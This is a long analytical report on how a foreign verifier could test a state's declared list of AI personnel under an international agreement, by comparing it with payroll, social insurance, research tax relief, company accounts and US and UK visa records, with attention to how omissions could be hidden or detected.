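# Checking a State's List of AI Staff Against Payroll, Social Insurance, Visa and Professional-Network Records

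## What a list of AI staff would declare, and what checking it means

A declaration of AI staff is a list that a state would submit under an international agreement, naming the people who work on its most advanced AI systems. In arms control, states commonly declare weapons and sites, and the other parties look for discrepancies. Suppose a state declares 800 people and gives each person's name, employer, job and place of work. Another government then has to decide whether to believe the list.

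The declaring state submits the list, the verifier checks it, and the covered staff are the people the agreement requires the state to name. The verifier could be a rival government or an international body, and past treaties give some indication of which. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examines a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. Two-party treaties used the parties' own inspectors in 95% of cases, while treaties among many states used an institution's inspectors in 47.4% of cases. The choice affects which records the verifier can reach. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, points out that a third party lacks the intelligence capabilities of a major state, though the state under inspection may trust it more.

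### Correctness and completeness

Correctness is whether the entries for the named people are true. Completeness is whether the list names everyone it should.

Of the two, correctness is much the easier to establish. The verifier takes an entry and asks whether this person exists, whether the laboratory employs her and whether she does the job that the entry gives. With 800 entries the work is tedious, but it ends. A verifier short of time can also take a sample. If 40 of the 800 entries were false, a random draw of 100 names would contain at least one of the 40 more than 99 times in 100. (Recognising it as false is a separate problem, and depends on how good the records are.)

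Now suppose that all 800 entries are true but the state has left out a team of 60 who work in another city. Every check of the 800 will succeed, and no amount of sampling from the list will reveal the 60. To find them, the verifier has to start from another source, such as a payroll or border-crossing records, and look for people who should be on the list but aren't. Finding one is enough to show that the list is incomplete, but finding none doesn't prove that it is complete, because the payroll may omit the same 60 people. Statisticians can sometimes use the overlap between several incomplete lists to estimate how many people are missing, but an estimate doesn't prove that nobody is.

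Some omissions from the list involve no deceit. A technician who keeps the cooling running in a data centre contributes to training a model, in the sense that the training would stop without her. Whether she "works on" the model depends on how the agreement defines covered staff, so her absence from the list may reflect a disagreement about the definition rather than a violation.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state can credibly describe what a given team does, but it is very hard for it to show that "no team exists doing a particular kind of work". Even a government that has truthfully listed all its AI staff has no document proving that the list is complete.

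The same authors describe how inspectors deal with the asymmetry. Inspectors focus on what has been declared, because declared items are limited in number and the claims about them are concrete, but they also search for omissions. They also use any input whose total quantity is known. If a verifier knows roughly how many AI chips a country has and can account for nearly all of them, the remainder limits how large a hidden project could be. This last method does not work well for people. Nobody knows how many engineers in a country could help build an advanced model, so subtracting the 800 from that total gives nothing useful.

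### Proposals for monitoring the people

Even the closest proposals do not quite ask states for a list of AI staff. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) offers the most explicit proposal, a draft treaty by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants states to halt the development of AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. The treaty would limit the computing power anyone may use to train a model, and ban research that makes training more efficient or undermines the monitoring of chips. To check the research ban, Article IX would have each state give a domestic agency the job of maintaining relationships with researchers in neighbouring fields. An international division would develop further checks, which "could include" interviews, auditors stationed inside high-risk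 organisations, and monitoring of researchers' employment status.

Another version of the clause, in *Article IX* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is broader, covering the "employment status and whereabouts" of researchers. Adding whereabouts means a verifier would need border and residence records as well as the payroll and tax files that bear on employment status. Both versions apply to people who used to work on restricted topics or who now work on adjacent ones, so they cover former staff whom a list of current employees would omit. Neither version explicitly requires a declaration, though it is hard to see how anyone could monitor researchers' employment without first listing them.

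Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the International Science and Technology Center, which states established in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear researchers employed in peaceful work and in touch with foreign colleagues. The centre shows that states have cared where weapons scientists work, but it is a weaker precedent for monitoring them because it worked mainly by offering them jobs.

Baker and colleagues treat the staff as witnesses. They set out six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations alone. One layer relies on security features inside AI chips and two on separate devices attached to them. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and the work of national intelligence agencies. These rely on people, and on how hard it is for a large group to keep a secret. In a whistleblower programme, employees might confidentially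 read some of their employer's claims and then regularly meet the verifier in person, so that anyone who knew a claim to be false could report it safely. Interviews work even on people who don't want to report anything, because a group that has agreed on a lie may struggle to tell it consistently.

A staff list would help decide whom to invite in the whistleblower and interview layers, so any omissions would weaken those layers too. If the state leaves the 60 off the list, nobody will interview them, and the 800 who do attend may know nothing about the other city. Baker and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, in which a violator could confine the forbidden work to a small, well-vetted group and keep it under surveillance. They summarize the effectiveness of all three personnel layers as "unclear". They rank document checks lower still, placing financial audits and open-source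 information such as social media posts among 15 supplementary mechanisms that they consider too narrow in scope or too easy to circumvent to stand alone. They add that forging accounts becomes harder when employees have a way to report the forgery.

Harack and colleagues are more doubtful. In their appendix on personnel, they review controls a state might adopt, such as background checks, travel limits, rules on devices and secrecy laws, and conclude that it is in general extremely difficult for the state to convince an outsider that these are its real practice. A government can hand over detailed files on how it manages its staff while controlling the same staff through threats or loyalty tests that appear in no file. They also consider using AI systems to monitor key people continuously, but find that someone would still have to prove that these were the only people able to break the agreement.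 Such a system would also be an attractive target for spies. They note that even the location of a person's home or workplace can be sensitive for national security, which gives a state a legitimate reason to withhold details that a verifier would want on the list.

They prefer to count hardware, because they argue that a complete account of cutting-edge AI hardware is comparatively easy, while one of everyone who could know a fact is extremely difficult. Scher and colleagues' figures for the chip industry support this. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and data centres with more than 100,000 top-end AI chips are hard to hide because of their size and power consumption. People come from thousands of universities and can't be detected by their power consumption. The AI inspectorate proposed by Andersson Sundén and colleagues would likewise watch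 power grids, chip exports and cloud services first, then send inspectors to investigate anomalies. Their proposal has no register of staff.

Hardware checks have limits, though. Scher and colleagues think that finding a cluster of 1,000 chips might or might not be feasible, and that finding one of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. According to Baker and colleagues, if developers learned to train advanced models across thousands of ordinary consumer machines, the layers that depend on AI chips would fail, but the personnel layers might still work because such a large operation would probably need many accomplices. A small team with ordinary equipment and a new idea could evade both the hardware and personnel checks.

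So the list seems worth having, as long as nobody treats it as proof. Harack and colleagues recommend building agreements around declarations because a verifier then needs to find only a discrepancy. Once the state submits its list, if an engineer in the other city does covered work, her absence from the list is evidence.

No agreement in force at the end of 2026 appears to require such a list. The most prominent government arrangement on AI is the dialogue that the United States and China agreed on in late September. According to official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), its purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits, alongside a channel for communicating about incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report from the days after the summit, noted that neither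 side had specified what information it would share through the channel. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a mechanism for notifying incidents, not comprehensive governance of AI. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who in November described the dialogue in terms of prompt warnings of serious incidents and sharing good practice in testing models before release. None of these accounts mentions a list of personnel.

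### How many people a list might hold

Whether 800 is a plausible number depends on who counts as AI staff. The best public evidence is the lists of contributors that AI companies publish in their technical reports.

| Model | Developer | Core contributors | Everyone credited | Count by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 85 | 287 | Baker and colleagues |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 222 | 529 | Baker and colleagues |
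| Gemini | Google DeepMind | 712 | 1,254 | Baker and colleagues |
| Llama 3 | Meta | not given | 559 | Scher and colleagues |
| Gemini 1.5 | Google | not given | 1,135 | Scher and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | not given | 470 | Scher and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | not given | 199 | Scher and colleagues |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | not given | 177 | Scher and colleagues |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | not given | 168 | Scher and colleagues |

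The table does not show that Gemini took more than four times as many people as GPT-4, because each company decides for itself what earns a credit and what makes a contributor "core". OpenAI thanked Microsoft's cloud division for designing and managing the computing infrastructure but did not name its staff among the contributors, so the GPT-4 figures leave them out. Baker and colleagues warn that the credits probably omit many others who might know of a violation, including the people who build and maintain data centres, employees of suppliers, and product staff. The two teams of researchers also got different counts for Llama 3, 529 and 559, perhaps because one excluded outside collaborators and the other counted authors. A verifier who compared a declaration with these figures would start with an unexplained gap of 30 people.

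David Luan, then the head of Amazon's AGI research lab, gave a much smaller number in a 2025 interview. Scher and colleagues report that he was asked, in effect, how many people could be given a very expensive stock of computing power and left to build a frontier model, and he answered "sub-150". This is one executive's opinion, and it estimates how many people could be relied on to make a project succeed, whereas the credits list who took part in one.

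Scher and colleagues count 2,708 people across six counts and, after allowing for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that publish too little to count, estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 researchers. Beyond this group, they estimate that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences and around a million work for the relevant hardware companies. The three Chinese models in the table have 544 credited contributors between them. If a state with three developers of that kind declared 800 staff, the number would look reasonable, but so would 600 or 1,500, so the total alone can do little to confirm or contradict a list.

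Baker and colleagues expect that AI development could need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the engineering and research, which would make personnel-based checks somewhat less effective. A hidden project with 15 staff has fewer people who might talk or leave a trace in a tax file than one with 200. The remaining staff might be the organisation's leaders, those who build and maintain the data centres, and those who oversee the AI systems in use. Except for the leaders, these are largely the people whom the published credits leave out, so an agreement that defined covered staff as researchers could list the wrong people.

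Baker and colleagues put no number on the decline, but a 2026 incident shows that hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) can work at once. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models penetrated Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Breaking into a website is not AI research, and the figure does not measure how many researchers anyone has replaced. But it is close to the 800 people on the imaginary list, and agents have no payslips or visas to check.

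### Four questions for every record

A verifier needs records from outside the list to test the 800 names or look for the missing 60. Many are administrative records, meaning data that a government collects to run programmes such as tax, pensions or immigration. Others belong to companies, publishers or the researchers themselves. The same four questions apply to all these records, and the published credits of an AI model are a convenient first example.

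The developer writes the credits and has its own reasons to name more or fewer people. Records also differ in whether people report on themselves or someone else reports on them. An employer's wage report to a tax office is third-party reporting, so the worker cannot change the figure alone.

Few records contain exactly the fact in the declaration, so the verifier has to reason from what they do contain. A credit on an AI model, for example, links a name to that model, but it does not establish that the person was an employee, worked full time or is still there.

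Records differ in who can obtain them. Anyone can read a published credit, but tax files are usually confidential. A foreign verifier may have to get them from the declaring state, which then chooses what to hand over.

*Who could alter it?* The developer can drop a name before publication, and a government with enough influence over the developer can ask it to. The value of a match depends largely on who could alter the records. If the ministry that compiled the list also controls the payroll file, it can leave the same 60 people out of both, and the two will still agree. Two sources are independent when their errors and falsifications do not share a cause. Harack and colleagues estimate the chance of evading two checks by multiplying the chances of evading each, which is valid only if the checks are independent. If one ministry can edit both files, they count as a single check.

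## Payroll, tax and social insurance records

A laboratory that employs an engineer usually has to withhold tax from her salary, pay into pension or insurance funds on her behalf, and report the payments to the government under her name and a personal number. In many countries these reports are the closest thing to a register of who works for whom. They help a verifier because employers have to file them whether or not an AI agreement exists. But they identify a person's employer much better than the work she does. The entries for an engineer who trains models and a colleague who negotiates office leases can be almost identical.

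### One salary in three countries

When an engineer joins an American laboratory in early January 2026, her employer reports her pay for the year on Form W-2. The Internal Revenue Service's 2026 form has boxes for her name, address and Social Security number, the employer's name, address and identification number, her wages, and the taxes withheld. The only box for an occupation, 14b, is for workers who receive tips. Sovos, a tax software company, gives the deadline for 2026 forms as February 1, 2027, so a verifier who relied on them could wait almost 13 months to learn that she had joined.

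The form's box for Social Security wages shows the same number for an engineer paid $300,000 and one paid $900,000, because Social Security tax applies only to the first $184,500 of pay in 2026. The boxes for total wages and Medicare wages have no such ceiling.

Employers also send each state a quarterly wage record, which the state uses to run unemployment insurance. The Washington State Employment Security Department requires each employee's name, Social Security number, gross pay, hours and occupation code. According to the department's *SOC code reporting required*, Washington first required the code in reports for the first quarter of 2024, which were due on April 30, so a January hire would appear within about four months. The department names Alaska, Indiana and Louisiana among the other states that use such codes. California's quarterly form has no field for occupation, which limits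 a verifier because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters there.

Washington's codes come from the federal Standard Occupational Classification. It distinguishes software developers from data scientists and from computer and information research scientists, but it has no category for people who build frontier AI. The department's *About SOC codes* allows an employer to give a job title instead, but this helps little with the several AI companies that call nearly all their engineers and researchers "member of technical staff".

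In the United Kingdom, the employer would report the engineer's pay through Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system for deducting income tax from wages. It has to send her name, date of birth, National Insurance number, pay and deductions on or before each payday, so there is almost no delay. The report doesn't include her occupation either. The government consulted in 2022 on collecting it but did not go ahead.

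A Chinese laboratory would create at least three records of an engineer it employs. It withholds her income tax each month and files a return under her identity number by the middle of the following month. It enrols her in social insurance, which covers pensions, medical care, unemployment and injuries at work. Employers have 30 days from hiring someone to do this, according to course notes for China's tax adviser examination. The laboratory also pays into her account at the city's housing fund, a compulsory savings scheme for buying or renting a home.

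| Record | Personal identifier | Longest usual delay | Occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Form W-2 | Social Security number | About 13 months | Tipped jobs only |
| US quarterly wage record | Social Security number | About four months | In some states |
| UK PAYE report | National Insurance number | None after payday | No |
| China, income tax return | Identity number | About six weeks | No |
| China, social insurance | Identity number | 30 days to enrol | No standard code for AI work |
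| China, housing fund | Identity number | About a month | No |

The employer supplies the information in all six records, so they are not independent evidence. Under one arrangement described in the Chinese course notes, the labour and medical insurance authorities calculate what a firm owes and pass the figure to the tax office, which collects it. A verifier could not then confirm a laboratory's contributions by comparing the tax office's figure with the labour authority's, because one is a copy of the other. Similarly, the employer fills in the American form only once, with copies for the Social Security Administration, state or local tax offices and the employee.

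### How accurate employers' reports are

The best-known test of third-party reporting comes from Denmark. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. Tax officials thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The following year they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

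*Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, an earlier version of the paper, estimated evasion at 0.3% of income reported by third parties, such as employers and banks, and 37% of self-reported income. The published estimates differ slightly but show the same contrast. Third parties reported 95% of all income, which implies that overall evasion was about 2%. The audits and letters led people to declare more self-reported income afterwards, but had no detectable effect on income reported by third parties. People who cheated on their other income apparently didn't cheat on their wages because they were unable to.

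*Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, 2012) cites a 2006 IRS study that found a similar pattern in the United States. Evasion was 53.9% where there was little or no third-party reporting and under 5% where there was a lot. This is weaker evidence than the Danish experiment, because self-employed people also differ from employees in other ways.

The Danish result suggests that if an employer has reported wages for a named engineer, she probably received them. It is weaker evidence that the records are complete, because auditors can only count the evasion they find. If an employer pays someone in cash and keeps her out of its books, even a careful audit of her tax return may not reveal the payments. The Danish auditors also did not set out to test whether workers' job descriptions were accurate.

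Another way to measure accuracy is to ask people whether they have a job and then look them up in the wage records. *Exploring Differences in Employment between Household and Establishment Data* (Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2013) linked answers to the Current Population Survey, a large American household survey, with employers' reports. The two often disagreed about whether someone was employed, even after the researchers allowed for known differences in definition. Disagreements were more common for marginal workers and marginal jobs. It would therefore be suspicious if a full-time engineer on $300,000 were missing from the wage file, but not if a doctoral student who spent ten weeks at the laboratory were.

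### Why large firms find it hard to lie, and whether states do too

An employer could agree with its staff to report low salaries, pay the rest in cash and share the tax saved. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez built a model to explain why large firms seldom do this. A large firm needs accurate internal accounts to run its business, and many employees see them. Any one of those employees can expose the fraud by showing the accounts to the government. She might do so after a quarrel with her manager, because she joined recently and has scruples, or because the government pays whistleblowers. Someone might also give an inspector the real accounts by mistake. The published version of the paper, *Why can modern governments tax so much?* (2016), concludes that such evasion is impossible to sustain in a firm with many employees and accurate business records.

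The risk of exposure grows quickly with the number of people who know the secret. If each person has a 1% chance of exposing it in a year, independently of the others, a secret known to *n* people survives the year with probability 0.99ⁿ. That is about 90% for ten people, 55% for 60, and one in 3,100 for 800. These figures depend heavily on the assumed 1% and on independence, which fails if the staff all fear the same manager. The accounts also matter, because without them the employee has no evidence except her word.

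In the model, an employee exposes the fraud to a government that wants to know about it because it is losing tax. If the state itself leaves the team of 60 off its list, an employee who goes to the government is informing the people who arranged the omission. They have no reason to reward her and may well punish her. The quarrels, scruples and mistakes still happen, but the evidence never leaves the country unless she can reach the verifier, perhaps through the whistleblower programmes that Baker and colleagues propose.

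Fewer people also need to know the secret. A firm that underpays tax on 60 salaries needs the cooperation of all 60 employees, but a state can leave 60 people off a list without telling them. They still receive normal salaries, pay normal taxes and build up normal pensions, and may never learn that a list exists. If only five officials know, the same 1% risk per person means the secret has about a 95% chance of lasting the year.

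A government can keep accurate records of people whose work is secret. American intelligence employees, for example, have ordinary tax forms. Sovos notes that code P on the 2026 W-2, which covers certain moving expenses, now extends to them. To deceive a verifier, a state may therefore only have to remove 60 rows from the copy it hands over, without falsifying its own files.

So the model, as it stands, gives little reassurance about a state. An agreement could restore some of the risk of exposure by letting employees check whether they are on the list. Article 4 of China's Social Insurance Law already gives individuals a similar right to consult their contribution records and monitor whether their employer is paying. If employees could check the declaration too, each of the 60 left off it could discover the omission, and her payslips or tax forms would be evidence of it. A state would find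 employees' copies harder to remove than rows in a database. However, the IRS notes that the employee's copy of a W-2 may show only the last four digits of the Social Security number, which makes matching it less certain. The right would also be much less useful in a country where using it was dangerous.

### Underpaid social insurance in China

A more ordinary problem with Chinese social insurance files is that employers and workers have long agreed not to pay contributions. Sixth Tone, a Shanghai-based news outlet, reports that workers contribute about 10% of their wages and employers add 20% to 28%, for a total of about 30% to 38%. China Daily's *SPC clarifies mandatory social insurance payment obligation* (2025) reports that the Supreme People's Court found that some companies cut labour costs by paying no contributions, and some workers asked to receive the contributions in cash.

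A September 2025 research note by Japan's NLI Research Institute describes such agreements as a long-standing practice. It compares the number of insured urban employees with the number of people working in cities and concludes that coverage is not high. The gap somewhat overstates evasion, because the city total includes self-employed people, for whom this insurance is voluntary. Firms can also enrol a worker but under-report her wage. Recent surveys by 51Shebao, a Chinese payroll company, found that fewer than a third of firms contribute on the full legal wage. Because 51Shebao sells help with compliance, its surveys are better treated as a sign that under-reporting is common than as a measurement of it.

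In August 2025 the court issued an interpretation of labour law that covers these agreements, and it took effect on September 1. *《解释二》和《<解释二>征求意见稿》条款对比表*, a comparison of the draft and final texts by the Chinese law firm Global Law Office, sets out Article 19, which voids any agreement not to pay social insurance and any worker's promise to go without it. A worker who resigns because the employer hasn't paid it can claim compensation. Sixth Tone describes a case the court published with the interpretation, in which a security guard named Zhu had signed a contract waiving his insurance. The court held the waiver invalid and upheld his right to end the contract.

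Social insurance contributions were already compulsory in China before the top court's legal clarification, and The East is Read's *Why a Legal Clarification on Social Security Shook China’s Public Debate* describes official newspaper commentaries stressing that nothing fundamental had changed. Yet Caixin's *China’s Top Court Reaffirms Worker Rights in Social Insurance Disputes* (2025) reports that millions of workers and employers received the clarification as if it were a sweeping reform. People would hardly have reacted that way if most employers had been paying in full.

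In terms of the collusion model, the court has given the worker, one of the two parties, a reason to break the deal. That reason is weaker than under the draft because the final text makes compensation depend on resigning, so a worker who wants to keep her job gains less by complaining.

A verifier should be slow to treat a gap in the insurance file as proof of concealment. If a laboratory declares 800 people and the file has 770, the other 30 may have agreed to take cash instead of insurance. This is less plausible for senior engineers at a well-funded company than for security guards at a small one, so if the 30 are engineers, the verifier could ask for their tax returns or housing fund accounts. The insurance file is more reliable for the employer's identity and the dates of employment than for pay, since contributions stop rising once pay reaches about three times the local average wage.

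Article 19 allows an employer who later makes up missing contributions to recover the cash it had paid the worker instead, so a contribution for 2024 can enter the file in 2026. If the verifier sees only the month that a payment covers, it cannot tell whether the record was made at the time or the week before the inspection.

### Tax claims that identify researchers

Claims for research tax relief come closer to showing what people do. Many governments reduce a company's tax if it does research. Wages are often the largest cost in a claim, so the company has to work out which employees did research and how much of their time it took. Its working papers may list those employees even when the claim doesn't.

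The United States briefly went further. From 2022, the IRS required companies seeking a refund under the research credit to name the people who carried out each research activity and state what information each had hoped to discover. A declaration of AI staff would need much the same details. The IRS dropped the requirement for names in 2024 but can still ask for them in an audit.

Companies have a reason to exaggerate their research spending, because it can lower their tax. The British tax authority estimated that error and fraud accounted for about 17% of the cost of research tax relief in 2020–21. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studied Chinese firms that could pay less tax if their research spending passed a threshold, and estimated that relabelled expenses made up about a quarter of reported research spending.

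The tendency to overcount researchers when claiming tax relief can help a verifier, because a state that wants to hide researchers has the opposite incentive. Suppose the laboratory claims relief on the wages of 900 people and the state declares only 800 researchers. Some of the extra 100 may be managers whom the company has loosely classed as researchers. But the company claimed all 100 as researchers for its own reasons, and the verifier can ask what they do.

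If the company also leaves all 60 hidden engineers out of its claim, it forgoes the credit on their wages, which total $18 million a year at $300,000 each. The main British scheme has paid a 20% credit since April 2024, so the omission would cost the company $3.6 million a year before tax. A company would notice that loss, but a government could easily reimburse it.

China's certification of high-technology enterprises looks even more promising, because it depends on the number of staff. A certified company pays corporate income tax at 15% instead of 25%. Among other conditions, at least 10% of its employees must work on research and related technical activities, and it can generally count only people who have worked there for at least 183 days in the year. Companies therefore have to submit information about their technical staff, and those near the threshold have an incentive to overstate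 how many they have.

An AI laboratory would be far above the threshold. If it has 1,150 employees, it needs 115 researchers and gains nothing under this rule by documenting more. It could submit 300 names, still qualify, and leave out 500 other researchers without intending to conceal them. A person's absence from the certification file therefore means less than her absence from a claim for China's separate deduction for research costs, where each extra salary saves tax.

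### Checking a list against a firm's accounts

A foreign verifier cannot normally open any of these files. Tax offices exchange some records under treaties, but mainly to collect tax. Outsiders can see little beyond totals.

Companies in China file annual reports for the previous year to a public register by the end of June. A company can choose not to publish its number of employees, but the report usually shows how many people it has enrolled in each kind of social insurance. Commercial databases repackage these figures, though since about 2023 several have restricted access from outside China. Each count covers a single legal entity rather than a whole corporate group. DeepSeek, for instance, operates through companies in Hangzhou and Beijing, so a verifier who looked up only one would miss part of the staff.

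British companies publish their average number of employees for the year, and all but the smaller ones also publish their total spending on wages, social security and pensions. In the United States, listed companies publish a headcount, while private ones do not have to publish accounts.

The laboratory with 800 declared staff shows how such totals can help. Its accounts show 1,150 employees, and the state explains that the other 350 work in sales, law, finance and administration. If the declared staff earn $300,000 on average and the others $120,000, disguising the 60 missing engineers as office workers would leave the headcount unchanged but make the wage bill higher than the state's explanation implies.

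| | If the list is complete | If 60 engineers are among the "other" staff |
|---|---|---|
| Declared staff | 800 × $300,000 = $240.0m | 800 × $300,000 = $240.0m |
| Undeclared engineers | none | 60 × $300,000 = $18.0m |
| Other staff | 350 × $120,000 = $42.0m | 290 × $120,000 = $34.8m |
| Headcount | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| Wage bill | $282.0m | $292.8m |

The verifier expects $282.0 million and finds $292.8 million in the accounts. The $10.8 million gap is less than 4% of the wage bill and could have many innocent explanations. It would disappear if the declared engineers earned $313,500 on average instead of $300,000. A good year for sales commissions could close it too. The test also assumes that the verifier knows what each group earns, and the verifier would probably get those figures from the state it is checking.

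Timing can produce a much larger discrepancy, because company accounts may give an average for the year, whereas a declaration would probably describe a single day. A laboratory that grew steadily from 1,000 people in January to 1,300 in December averages 1,150. If the list is dated December 31, the state has to account for 500 other employees, and 60 engineers would be easier to miss among them.

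Individual records make the same check far stronger. With the pay of all 1,150 employees, the verifier can set aside the 800 on the list and sort the remaining 350 by salary. The 60 engineers would be near the top, alongside some lawyers and sales directors, and the verifier could interview everyone paid above a threshold, for example $200,000. Names aren't necessary at first, since pay and dates of employment would be enough to choose whom to ask about. If a verifier could negotiate access to only one record in this section, the laboratory's full payroll would probably be the best choice, because it includes the people the state says don't count.

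Pay in shares complicates these comparisons. Engineers at AI companies may receive much of their pay as equity, and at a private company a share award may not become taxable until the company is sold or listed on a stock exchange. Until then an engineer's W-2 can show only her cash salary, and several years of awards may then appear in a single year. The company's accounts typically spread the cost over the years in which she earns the shares. If the 800 declared staff each received shares costing $200,000 a year, the total would be $160 million, and a 7% error in valuing them would exceed the $10.8 million gap. The verifier should leave equity out of the wage-bill comparison where the accounts list it separately. Chinese law has not settled how to treat share awards. The draft of the court's 2025 interpretation classed disputes over shares given as pay for employment as labour disputes,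 but the final text dropped the clause.

### Staff on another payroll

If the 60 engineers are on another organisation's payroll, the laboratory's headcount and wage bill match the declaration. The simplest cases involve no deceit. A freelance engineer in the United States receives a different tax form from an employee, and one in Britain may invoice through her own company. Someone seconded from a university usually stays on its payroll. Microsoft pays the staff who run its data centres, even when another company trains its models there.

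In China, many workers are employed by agencies that send them to other firms and pay their social insurance. Regulations generally limit such workers to 10% of a firm's total, but for a laboratory of 1,150 that is about 115 people, enough to cover the missing team of 60. Social insurance is also local, so a company with no branch in the city where the 60 work might use an agency there. The company's own insured headcount would then leave out the whole team for an innocent reason.

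Several clauses in the court's interpretation deal with employers who make it unclear who employs a worker. Article 3 covers people who work for several affiliated companies at once or in turn. If a worker has a written contract, the court follows it. If not, it considers who manages her, what she does, who pays her and who pays her insurance. Article 10 covers an employer that moves a worker's contract to a different company while she keeps the same post in the same place under the same management. The employer does this to avoid giving her a permanent contract, but the same move would also take an engineer off a laboratory's payroll while she continued to work there.

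A verifier could borrow the court's approach and define covered staff by who directs their work, regardless of who pays them. The declaration would then have to name each person's paying organisation and its tax number. This makes honest cases easy to check, since the verifier knows which payroll to request. Searching by person instead of by firm also helps. An American with two employers in a year has two W-2s under one Social Security number, so her tax record reveals a second job that neither employer's payroll would show. That search would fail for someone working under a stolen identity.

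State bodies are the hardest to check. According to the Chinese course notes, government organs and public institutions register for social insurance through an older procedure than companies do, so a public research institute would not appear in the company register. The Chinese military also runs its own insurance scheme. If the state gave the 60 engineers military posts, they could drop out of the ordinary insurance file, and the verifier would need records that few armed forces would show a foreigner.

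## Visa files, border records and exit controls

Visa files can show what a foreign engineer does, which payroll records rarely do. Her employer usually has to explain to an immigration office why it wants her, and the resulting file can describe her job, her degree and her place of work. Immigration offices also keep files on people who have since gone home. A government checking another state's declaration may therefore already hold records of some of that state's engineers from when they studied or worked abroad, and the declaring state can't edit those records.

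### An H-1B case, step by step

The H-1B is the main American work visa for graduates in specialised jobs. Most private employers must first be selected in an annual lottery for 85,000 visas, but universities and non-profit research institutes are exempt from the limit.

Suppose a laboratory in San Francisco wins a place for an Indian engineer. It files a labor condition application with the Department of Labor, promising to pay her at least the usual wage for such a job in that area. The application gives the job title, wage, employment dates and work address, but not her name. The department publishes most of these fields every quarter. AI Analytics, a private website, lists the employer's tax number and an occupation code among the published fields. The latest release covers decisions from October 2025 to June 2026, according to *OFLC Releases Public Disclosure Data and Selected Program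 Statistics* (2026), a notice from the American Immigration Lawyers Association.

The laboratory then petitions US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that decides such cases. The petition gives the engineer's name, date of birth, nationality, passport number, qualifications and duties. USCIS keeps petitions confidential and publishes only the number of approvals and denials for each employer. If it approves the petition and she is abroad, she takes the approval to an American consulate, which takes her fingerprints and normally interviews her. The consulate also keeps its file confidential. Her approval lasts up to three years, and she can usually extend it to six.

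Anyone can therefore learn that the laboratory wanted to hire a machine-learning engineer at a particular address for $300,000 a year, but only the American government can see who the engineer is. Information about other work permits is similarly split between public and government-only records.

| Record | Names the worker | Describes the job | Open to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-1B labor condition application | No | Title, occupation code, wage, worksite | Most fields |
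| H-1B petition | Yes | Duties and qualifications | Totals per employer |
| O-1 petition | Yes | Duties and evidence of achievements | No |
| US green card labor certification | Yes | Title, duties, wage, worksite | Many fields, without the name |
| UK register of sponsors | No | No | Yes |
| UK certificate of sponsorship | Yes | Occupation code, salary, duties | No |

The O-1 is a visa for people of "extraordinary ability", and it suits senior AI researchers because it has no annual limit. The employer must show the person's achievements, typically with prizes, papers, a high salary and letters from experts. An O-1 file explains a researcher's work more fully than any other work permit file, but O-1 cases don't appear in the Department of Labor's public files because they don't need a labor condition application.

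For most green cards that depend on a job, the employer must first show that it could not find a suitable American worker. The U.S. Department of Labor's *PERM Record Layout FY2026 Q2* (2026) describes the published fields for these cases, which include the wage and the street address of the worksite. The department leaves long free-text answers, such as job duties, out of its spreadsheets because they are hard to extract, though they would have been the most useful part for a verifier. The most distinguished researchers can skip this stage and petition for themselves.

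Britain publishes a register of the organisations that may sponsor foreign workers. It lists each sponsor's name, town and type of licence, but not the number of people sponsored, so it shows only that a laboratory is allowed to hire foreigners. The details of each job are in a certificate that the employer issues through a Home Office system. Researchers on Britain's Global Talent visa have no sponsor and can change employers without telling the Home Office.

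### Searching the published files for omissions

Because the American application gives an address for each job, the public files are more useful for finding omissions than for checking names. Suppose the United States is the declaring state and has left out the team of 60 in another city. If 12 of them hold H-1B visas, their employer should have told the Department of Labor where they work. A foreign verifier could search the files for highly paid machine-learning jobs in cities where the declaration lists nobody, without requesting anything from the US government. The search would probably miss a secret government project, because American security clearances generally go only to citizens.

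The files are a poor basis for a headcount. *H-1B Wage Analytics*, a private analysis of applications from October to December 2025, discarded uncertified and implausible records and kept 108,529, which covered about 206,000 jobs that employers intended to fill. A laboratory can apply for ten positions and hire four people, and an employer files a new application when an engineer extends her visa or moves to another city. The employer supplies all the information, and the U.S. Department of Labor makes clerical errors too. Its *LCA Appendix A Record Layout FY2026 Q2* (2026) gives a reporting period of October 1, 2025 to March 31, 2025, with the end date before the start date.

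### How often the petitions are false

The best evidence on the accuracy of H-1B petitions is almost 20 years old. USCIS's *H-1B Benefit Fraud & Compliance Assessment* (2008) examined a sample of 246 petitions. The sample came from 96,827 petitions that employers had filed between October 2005 and March 2006, and it included approved, denied and pending cases (CCH, *H1-B visa fraud found, according to USCIS report*, 2008). Officials reviewed the documents for violations and then made site visits (Feinstein, *USCIS H-1B Fraud Guidance Memo Now Available*, 2012).

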